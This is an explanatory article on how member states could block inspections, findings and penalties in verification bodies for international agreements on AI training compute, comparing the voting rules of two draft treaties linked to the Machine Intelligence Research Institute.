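# Blocking of verification bodies in international agreements on AI training compute

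## Agreements on training compute and the bodies that would check them

An international agreement on AI training compute would limit how much computing power companies and governments may use to train an AI model. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, but no state has adopted one. As in arms control, rivals will not restrain themselves on the strength of a promise, so someone has to check compliance. The usual proposal is a verification body, an organisation that collects evidence on whether members keep the rules. The members would fund this body and vote on what it may do, and those with the most computing power, whose conduct matters most, will probably also have the most say. If one of them can prevent an inspection or suppress a report, the limits may fail even though the monitoring technology works. Blocking means using a power over the verification body to stop or stall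 a review that would otherwise go ahead.

### What a compute threshold measures

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its outputs fit a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions or multiplications). This total is easily confused with speed, which is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, performs 4 × 10¹⁸ a second in total and reaches about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A cluster a tenth the size reaches the same total in 1,000 days. A limit on total compute therefore applies equally to both clusters, although the smaller one is much harder to detect.

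A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which an agreement requires reporting or approval, or forbids the training run. An agreement can set more than one threshold, such as a lower one for reporting and a higher one for prohibition. The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, uses such thresholds and relies on chip tracking to enforce them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that drafters can also set the threshold in FLOP/s, and that either way they have to specify which types of chip count.

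Agreements on training compute would count the arithmetic used to train a model, although the worry is about what the finished model can do. Outsiders cannot reliably check a model's inner workings, and often its own developers cannot either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives this as the reason for looking at hardware instead. Developers of the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute in large, power-hungry data centres, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Chips are much harder to copy than algorithms, so governments can withhold them as well as count them. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten identify further bottlenecks upstream: three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and only the Dutch company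 ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. With so few suppliers, they argue, an agreement could in the worst case halt production altogether.

Compute is a proxy for capability, so if developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, the threshold has to come down. More actors could then break the rules from smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searches for hidden sites would fail well before the tracking of new chips does. By their account, satellites reliably find sites of about 10,000 top-end chips but may miss smaller ones. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also mentions that a developer can rent computing capacity in a country outside the agreement.

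### Rules, institution and technical means

Koopmanschap and Barten divide any agreement of this type into three parts. The rules set out the parties' commitments. An institution enforces the rules, settles disputes and penalises violations. Technical means, such as chip tracking, on-site inspection and export controls, are used to check compliance.

Much recent research on the technical means of verification is moderately encouraging. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led from Oxford, concludes that many possible AI agreements appear verifiable, some of them with existing hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that rely variously on features of the chips, devices attached to them and people, though engineers have yet to build much of what these approaches would need. Experts cited by the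 UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree widely about mechanisms inside the chip that rival states could both trust. Some expect production at scale within two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while others think this is impossible.

Even with good instruments, an agreement still has to settle who may use them and who acts on the results. Koopmanschap and Barten say they leave legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions out of their analysis. Like blocking, those frictions arise in the institution that uses the instruments.

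### From declaration to response

After joining the agreement, a member state would declare its large data centres, the chips in each and the training runs it plans. To verify the declaration, inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would monitor the data centres, meters would record power use and network traffic, and technicians would rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match.

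Suppose the meters at one site show far more activity than the declared work needs, and an engineer at the company reports a second hall that appears on no list. This raises a suspicion, but there may be an innocent cause, such as a faulty meter or a commercial service that somebody forgot to declare. Another member or the verification body's own staff may then request documents, an explanation or a challenge inspection, which is an inspection of a suspected site at short notice. If a request for an inspection succeeds, experts enter the hall, count the chips and examine the logs. After they report, the body finds that the member has complied, that it has broken the rules, or that the evidence is inconclusive. The last step is a response, which could be a demand to switch off the cluster, a cut in chip supplies or sanctions.

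Instruments can detect possible violations, but somebody must still investigate each suspicion and act on the confirmed ones. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) makes this point about enforcing export controls, which it suggests could serve as a testing ground for the tools of a later international agreement.

Declaration and monitoring are routine and apply to every member. A request, however, names one state, and each step after it needs a decision that this state may badly want to prevent, whether it is hiding a violation or only fears for its secrets.

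Checking before a training run starts is one way to reduce the load on the later steps. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out computing power would confirm the notification before granting access. This could catch a private developer who tries to train such a model without notifying anyone. It would do less against a government that runs its own data centres, since that government would control access to the computing power it wanted to use.

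### The council, the technical body and the vote

International verification bodies commonly have two organs, a technical body and a council. The technical body is the permanent expert staff that monitors, inspects and reports. The council is the political organ of member states that directs the verification body and takes its main decisions. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, these organs are called the Secretariat and the Board of Governors. Technical staff answer to the organisation, while council delegates answer to their governments and are not expected to vote impartially.

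The council's voting rules can decide a case before anyone looks at the evidence. For example, a 15-member council might vote nine to four in favor of a challenge inspection of the undeclared hall, with two members abstaining.

| Rule for approving the inspection | What it takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of votes cast | 7 of 13 | Inspection goes ahead |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 9 of 13 | Inspection goes ahead |
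| Two-thirds of all members | 10 of 15 | No inspection |
| Consensus | No member objects | No inspection |
| Simple majority, but one of the four opponents has a veto | That member does not vote against | No inspection |

The two-thirds rules are supermajority rules, which require a fixed share of the votes greater than half. The table shows that the exact wording of the rule can decide the outcome, because the two abstentions have no effect under one version and defeat the proposal under the other. Under consensus, a decision passes only if no member entitled to decide objects. This in effect gives every such member a veto, which is the right to defeat a decision alone. The suspected state also has a veto if it has a seat and the rules let it take part in its own case.

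The default outcome, which is what happens when the council reaches no decision, matters as much as the majority required. In the table, the default is that no inspection takes place. If a requested inspection instead went ahead unless two-thirds of all members voted to stop it, the same four opponents would need six more votes. The default matters even more under a consensus rule, because a single friend of the suspected state can prevent an inspection if the council needs consensus to approve it, while a single critic can make sure it goes ahead if the council needs consensus to cancel it.

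### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No binding agreement on training compute exists, and governments are not publicly negotiating one. A limit would mean little without the United States and China, which have so far agreed to talks on AI. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, traces the talks to a summit in 2023. Officials first met in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. When Donald Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

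At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and set a November date for the AI dialogue, according to CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not open up its technology while it leads. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Each government would first need to make its own companies report such events, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. The channel would therefore rely on self-reporting, without inspectors. It is a little unclear whether it is running yet. Kevin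 Rudd of the Asia Society told CCTV News in early October that he understood it was, but US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as still under construction in a November speech, which Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks mentions this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Three days before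 the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. States therefore already restrict compute across borders, but one rival imposes the restrictions on the other without its consent.

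Some in Washington doubt that an agreement could work. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said in September that with China "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). As a claim about technology, this is too strong, because the UN Scientific Advisory Board counts the amount and location of computing power among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon. His doubt is better justified for small hidden sites and for chips that both sides would have to trust.

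On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a declaration calling for work towards an international institution. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross certain thresholds. The thresholds concern capability, and the text does not mention compute. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, as Anews reported in *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The declaration is not binding and creates no agency, as the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. Its 22 signatories at launch included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa and the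 president of the European Commission. None of the five states with a veto in the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia) had signed, though the declaration remains open to others. Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch objected, in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on.

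Verification also has support within the AI industry. Two days after the Call, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a high-level UN Security Council meeting that states need systems to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Researchers from China and the West have meanwhile started to work on verification together. On 24 November the Safe AI Forum, a group that organises exchanges between scientists on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve authors, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026). They first consider the lessons of past cooperation and how far the two countries could work together on verifying AI. They then examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that can be checked. (For example, an inspector could test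 a claim that no run at a given site passed 10²⁶ FLOP, but not a pledge to "develop AI responsibly".) Next they discuss three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Compared with the tools in other proposals, the names suggest audits and inspectors, cryptographic evidence about a training run, and monitoring equipment in chips or data centres. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust. They note that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research and testing, as well as contact with the authorities and companies concerned.

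If the two countries did set up their own verification body, each would have a veto on its council, whatever the treaty said about majorities, because more than half of two members means both. Much would therefore depend on what happens by default when they disagree.

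## What counts as blocking, and where it can happen

A member blocks a verification body when it deliberately uses a power over the body to stop or stall a review, so disagreement alone does not count. A power over the body is anything that lets a member affect what the body does, such as a vote, a right to approve inspectors, a share of the budget or influence over the staff. A member can use a power by acting or by failing to act. A review is any step in which the body collects, judges or responds to evidence on compliance. A member stalls a review by delaying it until the evidence is gone or the training run has finished.

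The review must also be one that would otherwise go ahead. When the council in the earlier example voted nine to four for an inspection, the four opponents blocked it under the consensus rule, because it would have gone ahead if they had abstained too. By the same test, 14 members who vote down a frivolous request have also blocked it. Trapp (2019) uses the word in this neutral way in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, noting that a three-quarters majority can block a challenge inspection for chemical weapons. Blocking can therefore be justified, and it still counts whether a government is hiding a violation or sincerely thinks the evidence is weak. The danger for an agreement on compute is that one or a few powerful states can block a review that most others want.

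A veto counts as blocking if it stops a review, but not if it only stops a training run. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a run above 10²² FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a similar arrangement in hardware, where chips work only with a licence that several states issue together. If all of them must sign, each has a veto over the chips. A state could abuse such a veto to hold back a rival's industry, but the chips do not run by default, so the limit on compute still holds.

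### Four things that resemble blocking

Hidden cheating is the most familiar way to defeat an agreement. A state that trains a model in a secret data centre can avoid the verification body's instruments through luck or skill, without any power over the body itself. Better instruments would help to catch that state, but they would not stop a member from openly blocking the body after the instruments have detected a possible violation.

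A state can use its control of a site to turn inspectors away at the gate, but doing so usually breaks a duty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, inspectors have a right of access. If the state refuses to let them interview staff, they may record the refusal in their report as evidence, according to the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A state can also block an inspection in the council, which avoids the need to refuse inspectors access at the site.

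Ignoring a finding differs from blocking because the body has already done its work, and other members can still cite the finding to justify sanctions. *Who watches the watchers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that verification lets states see violations but doesn't give them the power to enforce the rules. However, if the offender or a friendly state votes to prevent the penalty, that counts as blocking.

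A state can lose a lot by leaving the agreement. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters. If there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence, members could still act against it, including by sabotage and military strikes. A state that stays and blocks keeps its chips and its seat on the council.

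A blocker can thus stay in the agreement without breaking any rule, which leaves the other members with no violation to punish. When Iran withdrew its approval of several nuclear inspectors in 2023, removing about a third of the most experienced group, the IAEA's head condemned the move but acknowledged that Iran's safeguards agreement formally permitted it (Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*). Blocking also leaves the original suspicion unresolved, so a suspected state that is innocent cannot be cleared. To prevent blocking, members would have to change the body's own rules and finances, because better detection and harsher penalties for violations both depend on a review taking place.

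### Where blocking can happen

A verification body is open to blocking at eight points, from its creation to the penalty. The examples in the table are fictional.

| Point | Example of blocking |
|---|---|
| Creation or renewal | The body's mandate runs for five years and needs every member's consent to continue. One member withholds consent shortly before the first inspection of its new cluster, and the mandate expires. |
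| Head and inspectors | The director's term ends. One member vetoes every candidate, and nobody else has the authority to send out a team. |
| Budget | A member vetoes the purchase of network meters, so the technical body cannot tell whether a site is training models or only running them. |
| Thresholds | Developers learn to get from 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP what used to take 10²⁵. The technical body proposes to lower the threshold accordingly, and one member vetoes the change. |
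| Permission to inspect | Power records suggest an undeclared hall with 20,000 chips. The council needs consensus to inspect it, and an ally of the host state objects. |
| Finding | Inspectors count the chips and recover the logs of a forbidden run. The suspected state vetoes the motion that declares a violation. |
| Publication | The council finds a violation, but one member vetoes the release of the report. Chip suppliers abroad see no reason to stop deliveries. |
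| Penalty | Everyone accepts that the run broke the limit. A member that sells electricity to the site vetoes the order to switch it off. |

A member that blocks the budget or the appointment of a director stops many reviews at once without having to defend a particular suspect. It can also give ordinary reasons, since governments often disagree about money and candidates. Blocking an inspection or a penalty draws more attention because it concerns one named state and one set of evidence.

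Blocking a threshold update is subtler, because it keeps the dangerous conduct legal. In the example, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP never comes up for review, and the developer has nothing to hide. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) warns that bodies which rely heavily on consensus can become gridlocked and fail to adapt, as happened in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by letting the head of the technical body change a threshold immediately when waiting would be a security risk. But the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and every council member has a veto, so a single member could block the change by withholding its approval for a month.

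How much harm blocking a finding does depends on how the body divides its work. Trapp explains that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the technical staff establish the facts and the council makes the political judgement about compliance. This division is not fully settled, because the text is vague and some of the convention's negotiators thought each state should judge compliance for itself. In a compute agreement with this division, a veto in the council would not erase the inspectors' count of the chips, and other members could still draw their own conclusions if they saw the report.

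Publication therefore matters more than its place near the end of the table suggests. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body must pass everything it learns to both the United States and China, so neither could keep an inspection report from the other. The public and the other members are less certain to see it. The head of the technical body may release details to them if this could reduce the risk of human extinction, but any council member can veto the technical body's decisions.

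### Votes, pressure and delay

Formal blocking uses a power that the agreement grants, such as a veto or the right to approve inspectors, and it often leaves a record of who did it. Less obvious rules can also be used to block. Scher and colleagues allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year on any member's territory, and in principle a state's allies could use up this allowance on harmless sites. The council would have to approve each request, so this would work only if it had become careless about granting them.

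Informal blocking relies on money and influence that a state already has. The state may pay its contribution late, threaten an official's career, or press other members to drop a request against an ally. (Vetoing the request would be formal blocking.) In the draft by Scher and colleagues, only council members fund the regular budget, and the council at first consists of the United States and China, so either could probably cripple the technical body by not paying.

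Governments can also put pressure on staff, and Trapp's conditions for sound verification include that staff take no instructions from any government. AI adds a difficulty over pay. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the salaries of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at the leading AI developers. The paper raises this as a problem of keeping staff, but a government could exploit the pay gap by encouraging its companies to hire the inspectors who know its data centres best. Other members would struggle to prove that this was blocking, because the companies would want to hire such people anyway.

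Delay can take either form. A council member might vote to postpone a decision until the next session, or a host government might be slow to issue visas. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits such tactics with deadlines. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives states 30 days to issue visas after receiving the list of inspectors, one hour to acknowledge notice of an inspection and 12 hours to get the team from its point of entry to the site. It also limits the opening briefing to three hours. Without deadlines like these, a government can delay indefinitely while claiming to cooperate, because being slow breaks no rule.

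### Hard cases

A state that objects to an inspector because it believes she is a spy is not blocking verification if someone equally qualified replaces her and the inspection starts on time, whether or not she is a spy. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly this way. A state may object to an inspector without giving a reason, but once it has notice of an inspection, it can no longer remove anyone from that team. If its objections leave too few inspectors, the head of the technical body refers the matter to the council. A state can also use this right to block inspections, by rejecting candidates until no competent team remains. The draft by Scher and colleagues is more vulnerable to this because the inspected state must approve the team for a challenge inspection. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, but the article on inspections has no provision for a state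 that approves hardly anyone.

A state that asks for a month to protect military secrets before inspectors enter a data centre is harder to judge, because its worry may well be genuine. An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, argues that each additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information, and that better AI analysis helps inspectors infer things they were not sent to find. Asking for time is not blocking, since the body can say no. If the state keeps inspectors out without the body's permission, it is refusing entry, and under the draft by Scher and colleagues it would be in breach after 24 hours.

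If the state instead uses its vote to postpone the inspection, the harm depends on whether the evidence survives the month. A cluster that performs 4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second takes about three days to pass 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in that draft, so a month without supervision would stall the review. Scher and colleagues let officials watch the site and search departing vehicles while inspectors wait for access, but someone inside could still delete the logs. If the technical body could switch off the chips and secure the logs on the first day, a month's wait would do little damage and would not count as blocking.

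Members can also defeat a proposal by staying away. Article III of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets up a 15-member council with a quorum of two-thirds, or ten members. Under Article X, a majority can approve a challenge inspection, but if six members stay away, the other nine cannot vote even if they all agree. If the six stay away to prevent the vote, this is blocking, and it is formal blocking because their absence takes effect through the quorum rule. A delegation that misses the meeting because of a cancelled flight has not blocked anything, since its absence was not deliberate. After one meeting, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether an absence was deliberate, but the intent is fairly clear if the same six delegations attend every session except those on a particular data centre.

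Finally, every member may suspect a powerful state while none dares to accuse it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states have historically not used formal challenge inspections against violators backed by a great power. Silence out of general caution is not blocking, since nobody has used a power to stop anything. But if the powerful state has warned the others that it would cut trade or withdraw military protection over a request, it has blocked the inspection informally. The effect on the agreement is the same in both cases, and the warning may never become public. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore want unusual patterns in computing activity to trigger an inspection automatically. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the technical body can bring its own analysis to the council without waiting for an accuser, but the council must still agree to inspect, and a powerful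 state with a seat there could then block openly.

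## Two draft AI agreements with opposite voting rules

Whether a powerful state could openly block an inspection depends mostly on how the council votes. Two drafts linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set opposite voting rules. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* came out in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In November, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the agreement by Scher and colleagues, which MIRI's *Summary* presents as one example of how states could prohibit superintelligence. Neither is a finished legal text. The September draft states that its writers are not policymakers and do not know international law well, and Scher and colleagues call many of their numbers best guesses.

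The two drafts set nearly the same limits. Both ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require a report for runs above 10²² FLOP, and require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Because the limits are so similar and the councils differ a great deal, the drafts allow a fairly clean comparison of voting rules.

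### Fifteen seats or two

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Majority | Consensus |
| Appointing or recalling the head of the technical body | Two-thirds | Consensus |
| Power over the technical body's proposals | Majority vote if 24 hours of talks bring no consensus | Each council member has a veto |
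| States outside the council | Yearly conference with one vote each | May join discussions if the council invites them |

In the September draft, Article III guarantees seats to the United States, China, Britain, France and Russia, but gives none of them the veto they have at the Security Council. The number of votes needed for an inspection is not entirely clear. Article III requires "a majority", and Article X a majority of the Executive Council, which most naturally means eight of the 15 members, whether or not they all attend. If it meant a majority of the votes cast, six would be enough when ten members vote. The drafters knew the difference, since they wrote "present and voting" into the rule for changes that the technical body proposes.

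On the stricter reading, a suspected state with a seat needs seven other members to oppose, abstain or stay away to block an inspection. Even acting together, the five permanent members would need three elected members to join them. Half of the elected seats come up for election every year, so a state could campaign for friendlier members, but it would have to start well before anyone suspected it. Blocking the appointment of a new head for the technical body is somewhat easier, since it takes six opponents if all 15 members vote.

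The draft by Scher and colleagues requires consensus for "all proactive Executive Council decisions", and without consensus nothing changes. Article II defines 20 terms but not "proactive". Approving an inspection is surely proactive, and finding that a member has broken the rules probably is too. A government that wanted to block such a finding would certainly argue that it is. Article III also sets no deadline for vetoing the technical body's decisions and no duty to give reasons.

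The November council can add members, but each would get the same veto. If each member had an independent 10% chance of objecting to a given inspection, a council of two would block it 19% of the time and a council of five 41% of the time. Real objections are not independent, because allies tend to object together, but under consensus an extra member can still only make blocking easier.

States outside the council have much less say in the November draft than in the September draft. In the September draft, a yearly conference elects the council's ten rotating members, adopts the budget and considers any compliance matters that the council reports to it. The November draft, by Scher and colleagues, has no such conference. Its council may show other states sensitive evidence and let them join a debate, but each invitation requires a council decision. A suspected council member could therefore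 probably block an invitation to a smaller state that had accused it.

### The comparison with the nuclear agency

Scher and colleagues write that their council "emulates the NPT's Board of Governors", referring to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board belongs to the IAEA, which is more than a decade older than the treaty, and it votes quite differently from the November council. Under the IAEA's Statute, each of the Board's 35 members has one vote. Most decisions need a majority of those present and voting, and the budget needs two-thirds. The Board often tries to agree without a vote, but it can hold one when that fails, and no member has a veto.

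The September council's voting rules are therefore closer to the Board's. The November council resembles the Board in other ways. Like the Board, it supervises a technical staff. The Statute also reserves some of the Board's seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, much as Scher and colleagues give the council's first two seats to the leading AI powers.

The consensus rule looks more like a legacy of two-party arms control. For the same article, Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, which left implementation and verification to the parties. Neither superpower could outvote the other under those treaties. Scher and colleagues apply this arrangement to an agreement that they want nearly every state to join.

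### An undeclared cluster in China

Suppose American intelligence finds signs of a hall in China with 3,000 unregistered AI chips. (The reasoning would be the same if the two countries changed places.) The draft by Scher and colleagues requires members to declare every cluster above the size limit and to update the register at least every 90 days, so the hall breaks the rules even if every chip in it is idle. Inspectors who got inside could prove the violation fairly easily by counting the chips. If they also found unauthorised training above the limits, Article II would require members to assume that its aim was to create superintelligence. China's best chance is therefore to keep the inspectors out.

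Article XI of the September draft sets a timetable for such disputes. Applying that timetable to the case with the November council, and then with the September council, isolates the effect of the voting rule. The United States first notifies China, the council and the head of the technical body. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify. China cannot block this stage because it involves no vote, but an evasive answer is enough to meet the deadline. On the fifth day, China replies that the hall is a telephone exchange.

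The United States then asks the council for a challenge inspection under Article X. China objects, so the council lacks consensus and the inspection does not take place. Nothing in Article III of the November agreement bars a member from taking part in a decision about itself. China can also stall without objecting, because the article sets no deadline for the council's decision. It can ask for better evidence, and then for time to study it.

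The council could try to prevent this by delegating the approval of inspections to the technical body in advance, which Scher and colleagues allow. Inspections would then go ahead by default, and China could no longer block them by stalling. But each member keeps its veto over any delegated power, so China could still block inspections, though it would have to do so openly, which might embarrass it.

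If China instead agrees to the inspection, perhaps because refusing would make it look guilty, it must open the site within 24 hours. But under the September draft, both China and the state that requested the inspection must approve the team, so China could still block the inspection by not approving one. If the technical body's own analysis led to the inspection, no state requested it, and it is unclear who besides China would approve the team.

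The yearly cap of 20 challenge inspections in any one country, regardless of its size, also gives China some protection. If American intelligence had a list of 100 suspicious buildings in China, inspectors would need five years to visit them all, and the chips could be moved in the meantime. A majority of the September council could raise the cap, whereas China could block an increase if it required consensus.

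If the inspectors get in anyway and count 3,000 chips, the council in the September draft then decides whether there was a violation. If it finds one, it can order extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that members take "protective actions" under Article XII, which range from cyber operations to military strikes. If the November council has to make these decisions, its consensus rule lets China block the finding or, if it allows the finding, each penalty. Scher and colleagues also suggest fitting chips with a remote switch so that the council can disable them when it cannot verify compliance, but China could veto use of the switch too. The United States could then only act alone, including by taking protective actions, which need no vote.

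The United States therefore needs the inspection, the finding and the penalty all to go ahead, and China has a separate chance to stop each one.

Under the September council, China can block the inspection in the same case only if it finds seven other members that will not support it. Otherwise, the inspectors go in on the sixth or seventh day. The United States may find the later votes harder to win, because a government that is happy to support an inspection may be less willing to call for sanctions against its largest trading partner. China is also large enough to have many ways of persuading other members to withhold their support.

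### The same hall in an allied country

If the hall is in a third state with no seat on the November council, that state has no vote. It can give evasive answers and reject inspectors, but beyond that it depends on an ally on the council. If China is that ally, its veto stops the inspection, the finding and the penalty, as before.

China would have less reason to use it, though. Scher and colleagues think that a halt by the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country caught up. Each therefore has an interest in stopping everyone else, including its allies. China might well decline to protect an ally that was building superintelligence for itself, but it would be much more likely to protect the hall if Chinese companies had put the chips there and were using them from China. An inspection rule that works against independent projects in third countries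 could therefore fail against projects that a council member has moved abroad.

A state with no ally on the council has no such protection. If the United States and China agree, they can have it inspected even if every other member of the agreement thinks the evidence is poor. The September council is less lopsided. A suspected state without a seat there needs eight of the 15 members to withhold their support. If it holds one of the elected seats, it needs seven others, just as China would.

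The imbalance is even larger when the small state is the accuser. Under the September draft, any member may raise a concern and ask the council for an inspection. Under the November draft, if Brazil suspected the hall in China, it would have no vote on the council, no right to attend, and little chance of getting an inspection unless the United States took up the complaint.

### Where a disagreement stops the training

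Whether the consensus rule favours the state that wants to train depends on what the agreement allows while a disagreement is unresolved.

| If the United States and China disagree about ... | Outcome under the November agreement | Effect on the limits |
|---|---|---|
| inspecting a suspected site | No inspection | Weakens them |
| starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The run does not start | Upholds them |
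| pausing a run that has already started | The run continues | Weakens them |
| sending chip-making machines to another member | The machines stay where they are | Upholds them |
| keeping an emergency cut in a threshold | The old threshold returns after 30 days | Weakens them |
| dismissing the head of the technical body | The head stays in office | Depends on the head |

Scher and colleagues' draft requires written approval from both countries' inspectors in every member state. A French company that wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP would therefore need the consent of two foreign governments, and an unrelated dispute between them could delay the training indefinitely. The technical body can make exceptions for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, but either government can veto those too. Blocking at this point harms developers and the people who would have used their models.

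The September draft reverses the rule on starting a run. A developer's government reports the run, and if the technical body does not respond within 30 days, the run counts as approved. The technical body can extend the deadline repeatedly by giving notice, although the government may appeal against excessive delay. A technical body with enough staff would probably respond or give notice in time. But if some members withheld its funding or blocked the appointment of its head, it might fail to give notice, and runs would start without any review. The September draft therefore makes inspections harder to block but leaves approvals more exposed to a weak technical body. Under the November agreement, a run could not start just because the technical body failed to respond, since the two sets of inspectors would still have to sign.

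Once a training run has started, a veto can keep it going. Under Article IV of the November agreement, the technical body can order a pause if monitoring shows worrying capabilities, but either council member can veto that order because it is a decision of the technical body. The United States could refuse to let a Chinese run begin, but once it had agreed to the run, it could not stop it if China vetoed the pause. A cautious inspector would therefore refuse runs that she might have approved if she could count on a pause later.

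The council must also reach consensus before one member can transfer chip-making machines to another. Scher and colleagues are less strict about chips, and presume that the technical body will approve their sale between members, because a chip is useful for a few years while a factory can make chips for much longer. They worry that a state might join, build up an industry and then leave. A veto over machine transfers makes this harder, but it also lets the United States or China keep a commercial rival from catching up.

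The lapse of emergency threshold cuts after 30 days could matter a great deal, because such cuts would probably be needed often. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 10²² FLOP in a little more than four years. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no report, so if one council member vetoed every reduction, developers could within five years train models that are forbidden today without telling anyone.

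Algorithmic progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed 7.2-fold. Their agreement restricts research on better algorithms, which should slow the decline in compute needed, but the same veto can block changes to which research is restricted. The September draft has the same 30-day limit on emergency changes, but a majority can keep a change in place after that.

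### Why Scher and colleagues chose this structure

Scher and colleagues' main argument is the power of the United States and China. The two countries lead in AI, no agreement is viable without both, and they would have an outsized say over restrictions and supply regardless of the text. Other strong states would join only if the agreement suited their security and economic interests, so Scher and colleagues leave the other seats to negotiation. Leaving aside whether great powers should have a veto at all, the argument from power supports giving both countries a seat, and probably a veto over new obligations. It less clearly supports letting a state decide whether inspectors may visit its own territory.

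Excluding the suspected member from that decision would require other members to judge the case, but the November council at first has only two members. The accuser would therefore decide alone, and could use the inspections to look around its rival's most sensitive sites up to 20 times a year. Neither government is likely to sign an agreement that allows this.

Scher and colleagues also want the agreement to adapt quickly. They argue that it will be more responsive if fewer parties are needed to modify it, and that the technical body can act fast as long as its decisions are not vetoed. This is convincing when the United States and China agree, since two delegations can probably settle a matter faster than 15. When they disagree, a small council has nobody to break the tie, and the 15-member council may well be faster.

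Finally, Scher and colleagues want to centralise only the functions that need it. In the September draft the verification body monitors the chips, while in the November draft the members monitor them and the technical body coordinates. The United States and China would check each other in parallel, without hampering their existing intelligence work. This softens the effect of the veto, because the United States would still have its own satellite images of the hall if China blocked the council from acting.

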